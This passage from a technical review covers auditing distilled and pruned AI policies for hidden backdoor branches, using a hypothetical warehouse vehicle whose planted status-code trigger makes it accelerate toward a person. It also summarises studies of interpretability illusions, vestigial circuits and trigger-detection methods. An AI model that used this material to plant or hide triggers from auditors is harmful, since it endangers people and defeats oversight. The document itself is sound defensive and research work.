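Test sets can also make detectors look better than they are. Trust-Hub, a widely used public collection, contains several versions of the same circuit with different Trojans. *Protocol effects on feature-based hardware-Trojan detection across Trust-Hub families* warns that if researchers divide the gates at random into training and test data, the detector sees parts of the same circuit in both. A high score may then show only that the detector has learned to recognise that circuit. Researchers who plant branches in policies to test a detector would face the same risk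 if they reused one policy with many triggers.

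## Simplified models that match on familiar data and diverge elsewhere

Like Trojan detectors, simplified models can look better than they are if researchers test them only on inputs like those used for the simplification. In *Interpretability Illusions in the Generalization of Simplified Models*, Friedman, Lampinen and colleagues (2024) simplified small language models and measured how often the simplified and original versions made the same prediction. In most of their tests, the two versions agreed less on new kinds of input than on familiar ones.

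### Matching brackets

In the first task, a model reads a string of nested brackets from left to right and predicts the next bracket. To predict a closing bracket, it has to find the most recent unclosed bracket and match its type. The strings had 20 types of bracket. The models trained on 200,000 strings with at most 10 levels of nesting, and each test set had 20,000 strings.

| Test set | What is new | Accuracy of the original model |
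|---|---|---|
| Seen structures | Bracket types only: ([])[] becomes {()}() | 100% |
| Unseen structures | The order of opening and closing brackets | nearly 100% |
| Unseen depth | Nesting of up to 20 levels | about 75% |

The strings with seen structures had at most 30 brackets, so Friedman and colleagues tested short and long unseen structures separately. Otherwise, length alone might have explained a difference in results between seen and unseen structures.

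The models were two-layer transformers, the type of neural network behind current language models. The first layer computes the approximate nesting depth of each position. The second uses this depth to find the matching bracket. It computes a list of numbers called a query for the current position and a list called a key for each earlier position, and gives the most weight to the positions whose keys best match the query.

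Friedman and colleagues simplified this second step in three ways:

- **Dimensionality reduction:** They found the directions in which the keys and queries of 1,000 training strings varied most, and discarded the rest.
- **Clustering:** They sorted the same keys and queries into groups and replaced each one with the centre of its group.
- **One-hot attention:** They gave all the weight to the best-matching position. This needs no data.

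Dimensionality reduction and clustering resemble coverage-based simplification, because both depend on which inputs someone recorded.

With only four of the 32 dimensions, the simplified model made the same prediction as the original on nearly 100% of familiar structures. On unseen structures it deviated considerably from the original, which was still almost always right. Clustering had a similar effect. The four retained dimensions clearly recorded whether a bracket's depth was odd or even, but recorded its exact value only roughly. That was usually enough on familiar strings, but on unseen structures the simplified model often chose a bracket an even number of positions from the right one.

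A version with eight dimensions also did poorly at nesting depths 11 and 12, where the original succeeded. No training string went that deep, so the procedure may have discarded directions that matter only for deeper brackets, much as a logic minimiser treats unobserved inputs as don't-cares.

An auditor who studied this simplified model would underestimate what the original can do on unfamiliar inputs. That mistake could be unsafe, because the behavior missing from the simplified model could include a planted branch. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of interpretability research, likewise warns that a mechanism missing from a simplified model may still exist in the original.

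### Completing computer code

Friedman and colleagues also trained larger models to predict the next character in about 200,000 Java functions. Each layer of these models has several attention heads, which each compute their own attention weights. The researchers simplified one head at a time and tested the resulting models on JavaScript, PHP and Go. The simplified models consistently agreed with the originals less often on these languages than on Java.

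The gap was small for spaces and Java keywords, which can often be predicted from nearby text, and larger for closing brackets and for names that had appeared earlier in the function. One head seems to find the earlier occurrence of a name so that the model can copy it. Simplifying this head reduced agreement on repeated names to 75% in Java and to as little as 61% in other languages, counting only characters that the original model predicted correctly.

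Some shifts produced no visible gap. Java functions with deeper nesting showed none, perhaps because real code offers other clues to the right bracket. Models that translate instructions into commands also showed none when they had to combine the verb "jump" with other words for the first time. A simplified model that passes one test on new data may therefore fail another. In a further example, from *Faithful to What?* (2025), a linear model imitated a neural network trained on Californian housing data. Its fidelity score stayed stable for the 10% of homes with the highest incomes but fell to 0.289 for the 10% with the lowest.

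### When the simplified model does better

The simplified bracket model with one-hot attention closely matched the original on everything except deeper nesting, where it was slightly more accurate. On some deep strings, the original gives the most weight to the right bracket but too much to others, which makes the prediction wrong. One-hot attention corrects this by putting all the weight on the right bracket.

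An auditor who used this simplified model to explain the original would see the rule "find the matching bracket and copy its type" and would not expect the original's mistakes.

Simplified control policies can also diverge from the policies they imitate. In *Interpretable Policy Distillation for Power Grid Topology Control* (2026), a decision tree earned an average reward of 5,584, compared with 4,530 for the neural network it imitated. In one scenario, the neural network kept the grid running for about 3,700 steps and the tree for about 4,800. Using the tree to predict when the neural network would fail would have given an answer about 1,100 steps too late.

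Zhang, Geng and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Circuit Evaluation*, measured how often simplified models can fail to reproduce the full model's errors. In one task, the language model GPT-2 small has to name which of two people receives an object, as in "Mary and John went out, and John gave a drink to". Researchers had previously identified small parts of the network, called circuits, that seem to do this task. With everything outside the circuit held at average values, four such circuits matched the full model's answers on 97.3% to 99.5% of the prompts the full model got right, but on only 11.4% to 41.7% of those it got wrong.

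Overall agreement hides the circuit's failure to reproduce most of the full model's errors, because the full model was wrong on fewer than 1% of prompts. The circuit, which researchers had identified by hand, reproduced 99.5% of the right answers and 15.2% of the wrong ones, for an overall agreement of 98.8%. Zhang and colleagues then restored 63 of the attention outputs that the circuit leaves out. On a separate test set, this raised the share of errors reproduced from 14.2% to 75.1% and lowered agreement on right answers by only 0.4 percentage points, so the omitted outputs had mattered mainly for the errors. Zhang and colleagues recommend reporting agreement on right and wrong answers separately, and counting an error as reproduced only if the circuit and the full model give the same wrong answer.

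### Readable rules and distilled policies

Rule lists also agree less often with the model they explain when tested on new data. In *Robust and Stable Black Box Explanations*, Lakkaraju, Arsov and Bastani (2020) explained neural networks with readable if-then rules, which they fitted to data on people from one place and tested on people from another. They compared MUSE, an existing method that fits rules to the recorded data, with their own method, ROPE, which fits rules to the worst of a set of small changes to those data. The table shows how often each method's rules gave the same answer as the network.

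| Prediction | MUSE, same place | MUSE, new place | ROPE, same place | ROPE, new place |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reoffending on bail | 75% | 59% | 82% | 77% |
| Graduating on time | 66% | 51% | 73% | 71% |
| Diabetes | 79% | 61% | 84% | 78% |

The ROPE results are for a version with a separate set of rules for each group of similar people. With a single set, ROPE's rules matched the network on only 64% of the familiar bail cases, but on nearly as many of the new ones (61%). ROPE protects only against the changes someone chooses to include. For the warehouse vehicle, including small changes to distance and speed would still leave the planted branch out of the rules, because a jump from code 0 to code 173 is not a small change.

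A policy also affects which inputs it receives next. In *Separating Decision Time from Decision Quality in the Real-Time Gap*, Shin, Lee and colleagues (2026) trained a small network to imitate a scripted player of a shooting game. The network chose the same action as the script in 98.4% of situations from games the script played, but in 88.8% of situations from games it played itself. It probably got into unfamiliar situations through its own errors and because the game sometimes moved on before it had decided. About half the situations in its own games did not appear in its training data, compared with 8% in new games played by the script.

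Shin and colleagues prove a bound that explains why this matters:

```
expected reward lost ≤ H × ε × Δ
```

H is the number of steps, Δ is the largest loss one wrong action can cause, and ε is the rate of disagreement in situations the imitating policy reaches itself. A log of the original policy is not enough to determine this ε. If the simplified policy is only an explanation, the original stays in control, so the situations that matter are the ones the original reaches, including any missing from its log.

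Much current work compares simplified models with the original policies only under ordinary conditions. In *Formal Verification of Learned Multi-Agent Communication Policies via Decision Tree Distillation*, Farooq and Iqbal (2026) turned the neural-network policies of cooperating drones into decision trees with about 1,800 tests each. The trees matched the networks on 97.9% of held-out decisions from ordinary runs. A worst-case bound adds up the 2.1% disagreement over 200 steps, giving 4.2, which is useless as a limit on the probability of collision because a probability can't exceed 1. In simulations from random starting positions, drones controlled by the networks collided in 0.2% of runs, close to the 0.3% predicted from the trees. Farooq and Iqbal state that their guarantees don't cover other starting conditions, such as drones that begin in a cluster.

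### Predicting unfamiliar behaviour from inside the model

In *Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?*, Li, Kaufmann and colleagues (2025) asked whether researchers can predict a model's behaviour on new inputs by looking inside it while it processes familiar ones. They trained 270 small transformers to label strings of round brackets as true or false. In training, every true string was properly nested and every false string had unequal numbers of opening and closing brackets. A model could succeed either by checking the nesting or by checking that the numbers were equal. The two rules give different labels for "))((", which is true by counting but false by nesting.

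All 270 models were at least 99% accurate on familiar strings. On strings like "))((", some counted the parentheses, some checked their nesting, and others did something in between.

Li, Kaufmann and colleagues then looked for attention heads that, on familiar strings, separated the positions where closing brackets outnumbered opening ones from the rest. Among the models with two or three layers, 96% of those with such a head labeled most of the unfamiliar strings by nesting. Of all the models that did so, 68% had such a head. In a second experiment, 79 models turned English statements into questions. Of the models that showed a similar sign, 76% followed the grammatical rule, and 85% of all the models that followed the rule showed the sign.

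When the researchers had already seen other models with the same training settings, such as the number of layers, those settings alone were a better guide than the attention heads. On a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, the settings scored 0.95 and the heads 0.85. When the researchers had not seen the settings before, the scores were 0.54 for the settings and 0.73 for the heads. This is evidence that familiar data can contain clues to unfamiliar behaviour, although an auditor can only find them if the simplified copy still contains the relevant heads.

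The heads don't always cause the behaviour they predict. When Li, Kaufmann and colleagues made every head spread its attention evenly, some models followed the nesting rule less often and others more often. This lowered accuracy on familiar strings by only 0.6% on average, and its effects on familiar and unfamiliar strings were weakly correlated (0.24). Anyone simplifying these models who judged the attention patterns by familiar strings would conclude that they hardly mattered.

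### Leftover circuits

On unfamiliar strings, 18 of the 270 models answered "true" if the first bracket was an opening one and "false" otherwise. They cannot have relied on this rule for familiar strings, because it mislabels half of those whose correct answer is "false".

Li, Kaufmann and colleagues suggest that these models learned the rule early in training and later learned to suppress it, but only on familiar strings. They call what remains a vestigial circuit. All 18 were among the 30 single-layer models trained without weight decay, a technique that shrinks a network's weights and so tends to remove parts that no longer help it fit the training data. None of the 60 single-layer models trained with weight decay ended up with the rule. Many single-layer models that ended up counting also seemed to use the rule earlier in training.

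The researchers did not locate the circuit, so this explanation remains a hypothesis. If it is right, ordinary training can produce a hidden branch that nobody planted. The branch would have no detectable effect on familiar inputs, so a tree distilled from those inputs would not contain it.

### A comparable test for interpretable policies

Friedman and colleagues simplified small transformers one component at a time, without planting triggers or deleting branches. Reducing a network's dimensions can slightly change the calculation behind every prediction, while deleting a branch from a tree changes the action only for inputs that would have reached that branch.

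Agreement after pruning therefore depends heavily on the test inputs. The vehicle's three-leaf tree matches the original on the whole log, but it would match on only 91% of inputs if distances and speeds were evenly spread and 10% of inputs had code 201. *Target-Model Skill in Explainable AI* (2026) makes the same point about scores for explanations of single predictions. An agreement figure means little without a description of the test inputs.

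An equivalent experiment would start with a set of tree policies, some with planted branches. Researchers would record each policy in ordinary operation and make three shortened versions of it, one statically, one by a structural cut and one by coverage. They would then compare each short tree with its original under conditions missing from the recordings. *A Unified Taxonomy and Evaluation Framework for Distributional Shifts in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) lists several suitable changes, including new starting positions, obstacles that begin to move and altered observations. It also lists changes to the rewards, but these would not affect the actions of a finished tree.

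Some tests should change one thing at a time. *Position* (2026), a paper on the science of AI, recommends shifts that preserve the supposed mechanism but break the shortcuts that could imitate it. For the vehicle, this would mean replaying ordinary distances and speeds with different status codes. Trying all 256 codes would expose the planted branch even if no one knew the trigger, but a longer code could have too many values to try.

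The researchers would need to measure agreement separately for each condition, for situations the original reaches and those the short tree reaches, and for decisions the original gets right and those it gets wrong. For planted branches, they would need to measure how often the short tree takes the planted action when the trigger is present. The statically shortened trees would serve as a control, since any disagreement with their originals would point to a mistake in the simplifier, the declared domain or the test. For trees small enough to compare exactly, the researchers could check whether their sampled tests had missed any differences.

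## What an auditor has to check before trusting the shortened policy

An auditor who has both of the warehouse vehicle's trees can use a program to list every input on which the six-leaf tree and the three-leaf tree choose different actions, rather than guess which test conditions might separate them. The list is useful only if one of those trees is the policy that runs in the vehicle, so the auditor should check that first.

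### Find out which version runs

Distilling and shortening a policy produces several versions of it. In their 2024 paper, Kohler and colleagues expressed each policy as a neural network, as a tree in the format of the library that fitted it, and as a Python program. The average decision took 466 microseconds with the network, 236 with the library's tree and 79 with the Python program. The most readable version was also the fastest, which gives engineers a practical reason to install it. But a supplier can just as easily leave the network running and hand over the program as an explanation.

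An auditor can tell versions of a file apart with a cryptographic hash, a short fingerprint that changes if even one character of the file changes. Garrido-Merchán (2026), in *From Black Box to Executable Logic*, converted neural policies into programs in the logic language Prolog and recorded a hash of the file that defines the task, so that anyone can confirm that all 30 training runs used the same file. The warehouse auditor could hash the tree on the desk and the tree in the vehicle and compare the two. Copying the file directly from the vehicle's storage would be safer than relying on a hash from the vehicle's software, because a supplier who planted a branch could also make that software report a false hash.

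An auditor has to check everything between the sensors and the motors, including the code that prepares the inputs and the code that carries out the actions. In *PolicyGuard*, Guo and Huang (2026) built some attacks in which the trained policy contains no backdoor. Instead, an "if" statement switches to a separate harmful policy when the trigger appears. If that statement is in the surrounding code, an auditor who reads only the policy file will find nothing wrong.

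### Compare the two trees exactly

In the vehicle's trees, each leaf's box of inputs consists of a range of distances, a range of speeds and a set of status codes. To compare two trees, a program takes every pair of leaves, one from each tree, and does the following:

1. Intersect the two boxes. If they have no input in common, go on to the next pair.
2. If the two leaves have the same action, go on to the next pair.
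3. Otherwise, report the shared inputs, because the trees choose different actions on all of them.

Every input belongs to exactly one leaf in each tree, so this procedure cannot miss a difference.

The vehicle's trees have 6 × 3 = 18 pairs. Nine have no input in common and five overlap with the same action. The other four are these:

| Shared inputs | Six-leaf tree | Three-leaf tree |
|---|---|---|
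| c = 173, d < 5 | accelerate | brake |
| c = 173, d ≥ 5, v ≥ 8 | accelerate | coast |
| c = 201, d ≥ 5, v < 8 | brake | accelerate |
| c = 201, d ≥ 5, v ≥ 8 | brake | coast |

The comparison reveals both codes even if the auditor has no log, has no triggering input and doesn't already suspect the status codes, but the auditor still has to look up what the codes mean.

An ordinary computer can check even larger trees in about a second. For example, a tree with 1,024 leaves and a pruned version with 32 have 32,768 pairs of leaves to check, and each pair needs only a few comparisons per input.

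If the program finds no differences, the shortened policy is faithful to the original over the whole declared domain, but it may still be dangerous, so somebody has to read it. The five-leaf tree from static simplification matches the original on every input, including code 173, where both accelerate towards a person.

### Policies that need a solver

Some trees have conditions that combine inputs. For example, the trees Kohler and colleagues published in 2024 can test the difference between two inputs, such as the height of the player's paddle minus the height of the ball, so their leaves cover regions with slanted sides instead of boxes. A program can still compare such trees one pair of regions at a time, using linear programming (a standard method for problems with linear constraints) to decide whether the two regions overlap.

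The pairwise method fails for large ensembles, where the combinations of leaves become too numerous to list, as they did in the attempts to extract planted rules from forests. It also fails for programs that do more complicated arithmetic, use loops or remember earlier inputs. For these, the auditor can put a single question to an SMT solver:

```
Is there an input x in X for which π(x) and π′(x) differ?
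```

If the solver returns an input with code 173, the auditor excludes that code and runs the solver again, until it either proves that no differences remain or runs out of time. A timeout does not count as a pass, and a proof is worthless if the translation into logic left out part of the program, as happened in the steel-mill audit.

In their 2025 benchmark, Kohler and colleagues measured how long it takes to check whether a policy ever chooses an action from a given range in a given range of states, which is a related type of query. For example, one might check whether a spacecraft close to the ground ever pushes itself downwards. They generated 500 random queries per task and reported times for those where the solver proved that the answer was no. The times rose steeply with the size of the policy.

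However, they measured this only on small neural networks. They left out trees because trees need a different solver, so the times would not have been comparable. For the same reason, they doubt that the verification times in Bastani and colleagues' paper show that trees are more interpretable than networks. The benchmark therefore gives no estimate of how long it would take to verify a shortened tree.

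Kohler and colleagues also say that designing queries to cover every risk is an open problem. An auditor of a shortened policy can avoid part of this problem by checking whether the original and shortened policies ever behave differently, since that single query covers every change. Risks that both policies share still need separate queries.

### Work out whether the differing inputs can occur

A difference between the shortened policy and the original is harmless if the inputs that produce it can never occur. To establish this, an auditor needs a model of the environment and a list of who or what controls each input.

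In a small enough task, a program can list every state that can arise. In Garrido-Merchán's main task, an agent has to pick up a key, unlock the door between two rooms and reach a goal in the other room. The program starts from all possible starting layouts, adds every state that any action could lead to, and repeats this until no new states appear. It finds 16,944 states. Because the program tries every action, the list includes every state that the original policy, the shortened one or any other policy could reach.

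Garrido-Merchán recorded the neural network's preferred action in each of these states and derived an ordered list of rules from them. With fully trained networks, all 15 runs produced a list of six rules with the best possible score, 0.8122. With networks that had stopped training early, the rules were worse at first. After at most two edits, 14 of 15 runs reached the best score and the last reached 0.8108. (The paper's abstract credits every run with the optimum.)

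The study also gives a guarantee about how much score the rules can lose:

```
score lost ≤ 2 · R_max · ε / (1 − γ)²
```

R_max is the largest reward in one step, γ discounts later rewards, and ε is the share of the network's visits on which the rules choose a different action, with earlier visits counting for more. With the study's values, the multiplier in front of ε is 19,800. For the fully trained networks, the bound came to about 990, which is too large to be useful because the score cannot exceed 0.8122. A refined version, which multiplies each disagreement by the reward it would lose, gave 0.0727, exactly the measured difference in score.

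Even the refined bound gives almost no weight to states that the network rarely visits. Garrido-Merchán calls this a blind spot and notes that the full list of states exposes it. If the warehouse model leaves out sensor faults and attackers, codes 173 and 201 are never visited, and both bounds on the loss from using the three-leaf tree are exactly zero. An auditor should therefore ask for both the bound and the list of states on which the two versions disagree.

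The vehicle's status code comes from other devices. The sensor's manual lists 201 as a fault, so that code can occur. No manual mentions 173, but anyone who can send messages to the vehicle can send it. To rule out 173, the auditor needs something that blocks undocumented codes, such as a filter in front of the policy.

Pong provides a real example of an input that someone else controls. The program that Kohler and colleagues printed in 2024 uses the height of the opponent's paddle in one of its six tests. In ordinary games, that height and the ball's height are 99.9% correlated, so it hardly matters which one the program reads. Many policies play worse in a modified game where the opponent stands still after returning the ball. When Kohler and colleagues replaced the paddle's height with the ball's height in that test, the program played as well as before in the ordinary game and avoided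 the drop in the modified one. An auditor using a model of the environment built from ordinary games would have dismissed the difference between the two programs as irrelevant.

### Prove properties of the policy and its surroundings together

When a question spans many decisions, the auditor has to give the solver the physics as well as the policy. In Bastani and colleagues' toy version of Pong, for example, the state consists of the ball's position and velocity and the paddle's position, on a screen 30 units wide and 20 high. They wanted to prove that the paddle never misses, but a game can go on forever and a solver cannot check infinitely many steps.

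They therefore proved that if the ball starts in the upper half of the screen, it must return there within 40 steps. The limit is 40 because travelling down and back up the screen covers 40 units, and the ball moves vertically by at least one unit per step. If this result holds from every permitted starting state, it applies again after each return, so the game never ends.

To check it, they divided the states into regions in which the tree takes one action and the ball follows one linear equation. The solver then searched for a starting state from which the ball does not come back within 40 such steps, and found one near the edge of the screen. They could remove this counterexample either by adding a node to the tree or by making the paddle slightly longer. The second repair changes the game rather than the policy, so the resulting proof holds only for the longer paddle. Similarly, a proof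 about a six-leaf tree doesn't apply to a three-leaf tree unless the two are exactly equivalent.

Their other proofs cover less. They had no equations for the real Atari game, so for that tree they verified only robustness, meaning that small changes to an input leave the action unchanged. For balancing a pole on a cart, they used an approximation of the physics to calculate a region of starting states from which the system settles at its goal. Their formula for keeping the pole up covers only the first ten steps.

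An auditor who reads that a policy is "verified" should ask exactly which properties were verified, which starting states were permitted, and what physics was assumed. The properties should include progress as well as safety, or a vehicle that never moves would pass.

### Check the running code against the printed policy

All the comparisons so far assume that the printed policy and the running code do the same thing. The published papers contain small mistakes that show how easily the two can differ.

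One error is the misprint described earlier, in which Kohler and colleagues' merged Pong fragment returns "UP" where it should return "NOOP". The full Pong program in the same paper has the same pair of conditions with "NOOP" in the second branch, so the mistake is probably confined to the example. The exact comparison would have caught it, because pairing the three leaves of one version with the two leaves of the other gives six pairs, two of which overlap but have different actions.

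Bastani and colleagues' printed formula for the ball's motion also has a mistake. It has a rule for each region, of the form "if the state is in this region, the next state follows this equation", and joins these rules with "or". A rule of this form is automatically true for any state outside its region, so the printed formula would let the ball jump anywhere. A solver using it would have found false counterexamples immediately. The solver instead completed a proof, so the code presumably used "and".

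Missing values cause a less visible kind of difference. Suppose the vehicle's distance sensor sometimes sends no reading. Python and most other languages can represent this as "not a number", and any test of whether such a value is smaller or larger than another comes out false. In the three-leaf tree, the test "d < 5" therefore fails, and the vehicle accelerates if it is moving at less than 8 m/s. An equivalent-looking program reacts in the opposite way:

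```
if d >= 5:
    if v < 8:     accelerate
    else:         coast
else:             brake
```

This version brakes when there is no distance reading. The two programs give the same output for every distance from 0 to 50 m, so an auditor who compares them only over the declared domain will see no difference. To detect how they differ, the auditor has to add "missing" to the domain.

Tree libraries have their own rules for missing values. In recent versions of scikit-learn, the Python library that Kohler and colleagues used, a tree whose training data had no missing values for an input sends a missing value to whichever child received more training samples. The printed conditions don't show this rule. XGBoost, a gradient boosting library, learns during training which way to send missing values at each test. Someone who rewrites either kind of tree as plain "if" statements can change its actions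 even if they keep every threshold the same.

An auditor also has to check for rounding, both in the printed tree and when the tree runs. By default, scikit-learn's text printout shows thresholds to two decimal places and stops after ten levels, marking each branch it cuts short. When the tree runs, the library converts its inputs to 32-bit numbers, which hold about seven significant digits, so a distance of 4.99999999 m becomes exactly 5 m and fails the test "d < 5". Ten nanometres make no difference to a warehouse vehicle, but a difference of about that size stalled the steel-rolling program.

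Rule lists usually end with a default. In Garrido-Merchán's programs, this is a rule with no conditions that returns the network's most common action among the remaining states. The program therefore always returns an action, even for a state that no other rule describes. An auditor can check the default on every state that reaches it in the key-and-door task, but in a task with too many states to list, unfamiliar inputs may reach the default without anyone having considered them.

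A short list of rules can also depend on code that isn't in the list. On a second key-and-door task, Garrido-Merchán derived nine rules from an 8 × 8 grid and applied them unchanged to 6 × 6 and 16 × 16 grids, where they scored 0.947 and 0.988. Decision trees that used absolute coordinates scored zero on the new sizes. The rules transfer because they contain instructions such as "move towards the goal", and a separate search routine works out which direction that is. An auditor has to read that routine too, since someone could plant a branch in it without changing any of the nine rules.

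Garrido-Merchán tested whether the Prolog program and the version used for the analysis chose the same actions, but only on a sample of states. For the main task, checking all 16,944 states would have been easy and would have shown whether the two always agreed.

### Justify every deletion

The comparison gives the auditor a complete list of what the shortening changed, and each change needs a reason other than "it never ran". The rules for aircraft software are a useful model. Under DO-178C (2011), the main standard for such software, developers derive tests from written requirements and then measure which parts of the code those tests ran. When the tests leave code unused, the developers have to find out why:

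- If the tests are incomplete, they add tests.
- If the requirements are incomplete, they correct the requirements and test again.
- If the code serves no requirement, they remove it.
- If the manufacturer deliberately switched the code off in this type of aircraft, it can stay, provided the developers show that nothing can activate it by accident.

So unused code starts an investigation, and deletion is only one of the possible results. For the vehicle, the investigation might go like this:

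| Deleted leaf | Why it never ran | Decision |
|---|---|---|
| c = 201: brake | The log contains no sensor fault | Restore it and add a test |
| c = 173: accelerate | No requirement mentions this code | Delete it and find out who added it |
| d < 5 and d > 10: accelerate | The conditions contradict each other | Delete it |

The resulting policy has four leaves:

```
if c == 201:      brake
elif d < 5:       brake
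elif v < 8:       accelerate
else:             coast
```

This tree has only one more leaf than the coverage-based tree. Comparing it with the original requires checking 24 pairs. Only two of them differ, and both involve code 173, where the auditor wants a difference.

If code 173 arrives, the four-leaf tree ignores it and drives normally, which is reasonable if the code has no legitimate meaning. Recording the code as well would be better, because its arrival suggests that somebody is trying to use the trigger. BlueChip's exceptions did something similar for disconnected circuits.

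Learned policies fit the aircraft model imperfectly, because nobody has written a requirement for most of their leaves. Shortening a tree from 1,024 leaves to 32 might also leave thousands of boxes to explain. An auditor could sort these by consequence, starting with the inputs where the original policy brakes and the short tree doesn't. If a branch was never visited, the resulting upper bound on how often it is visited can help the auditor rank ordinary faults, as long as the bound isn't applied to inputs that an attacker could choose.

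Whether a rarely used rule survives also depends on the pruning program's test for accepting a change. Garrido-Merchán's editing program accepts a change to the rules only if it raises the exact score by a fixed margin. Deleting a rule that never runs leaves the score unchanged, so the program rejects the deletion. Ringer and Tokic's DACP would accept the same deletion because the reward doesn't fall. Requiring an improvement keeps some useless rules, but it also keeps fault responses that the benchmark never triggers. This protects rules only during editing. The program that first writes the rules gives more weight to states that the network visits often, so it might never write a rule for a rare fault.

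### Search for triggers when exact comparison is impossible

Sometimes the auditor has no original policy to compare with, or the policy is a network or forest too large for a solver. Two methods from 2026 search a policy's behaviour for triggers, but their developers built both for neural policies and did not test them on trees.

*Plan2Cleanse* (Chen, Chin and colleagues, 2026) uses a simulator to search for triggers before deployment. Its program takes the attacker's role and tries sequences of actions that might make the policy fail. It builds a tree of these sequences, extends the ones that lower the policy's reward most, and sometimes tries something random. It then replays the best candidates to confirm that they work.

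Each search attempt could use up to 1,000 episodes. The table shows how often the search found a working trigger, alongside results for random search and PolicyCleanse, an earlier method that trains a second policy to provoke failures. The first two tasks are races between simulated robots, and the others involve a controller for a mobile phone network.

| Task | Random search | PolicyCleanse | Plan2Cleanse |
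|---|---|---|---|
| Four-legged robots | 58.6% | 59.5% | 94.6% |
| Humanoid robots | 3.0% | 60.9% | 99.7% |
| Phone network, trigger nearly always works | 1.3% | 94.9% | 93.6% |
| Phone network, trigger works fairly often | 2.0% | 48.4% | 90.6% |
| Phone network, trigger rarely works | 1.5% | 12.1% | 73.5% |

The search found no triggers in clean policies. This is a strong result, particularly for triggers that are sequences of movements, which no one could find by trying inputs one at a time.

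However, the method needs a simulator and a visible drop in reward, and Chen and colleagues acknowledge that it can miss rare triggers. It works best when a partly correct guess already makes the policy perform slightly worse, because the search can then improve on that guess. The vehicle's trigger doesn't allow this, because code 172 has no effect. The search could still try all 256 codes, but a 32-bit code has about 4.3 billion possible values, and 1,000 episodes with 200 codes each would cover only about one in 21,000 of them. The simulator would also need to place a person in front of the vehicle, or it might score accelerating as good driving.

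Guo and Huang's PolicyGuard works while the policy is running. They record 20,000 episodes in a clean environment and fit a statistical model of the policy's normal behaviour. For each new decision, the model calculates an uncertainty value for that combination of situation and action. A high value means that the recordings contain few similar combinations, which may indicate a trigger.

The evaluation used AUROC, the probability that the detector rates a randomly chosen triggered decision as more suspicious than a randomly chosen normal one. Guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect detector scores 1. PolicyGuard averaged 0.856 for triggers placed in the image that the policy sees and 0.859 for triggers consisting of an opponent's movements. On the attacks that switch policies with an "if" statement, which most resemble a planted branch, it scored 0.868 and 0.878. Most of the competing methods scored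 about 0.5. Only SHINE came close, with 0.826 and 0.810, but it can't produce a result until an episode ends.

These scores are good for research but too low for an alarm in a vehicle. Against one recent attack on Pong, PolicyGuard caught 75.3% of triggered decisions and wrongly flagged 10.1% of normal ones. At ten decisions a second, that would mean about one false alarm every second. Like other detectors that rely on clean data, PolicyGuard would probably also flag the policy's response to a sensor fault.

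The alarm described earlier, which sounds whenever the six-leaf and three-leaf trees disagree, is a much better detector for a readable tree. It catches every case where code 173 or 201 changes the action and never sounds for any other code.
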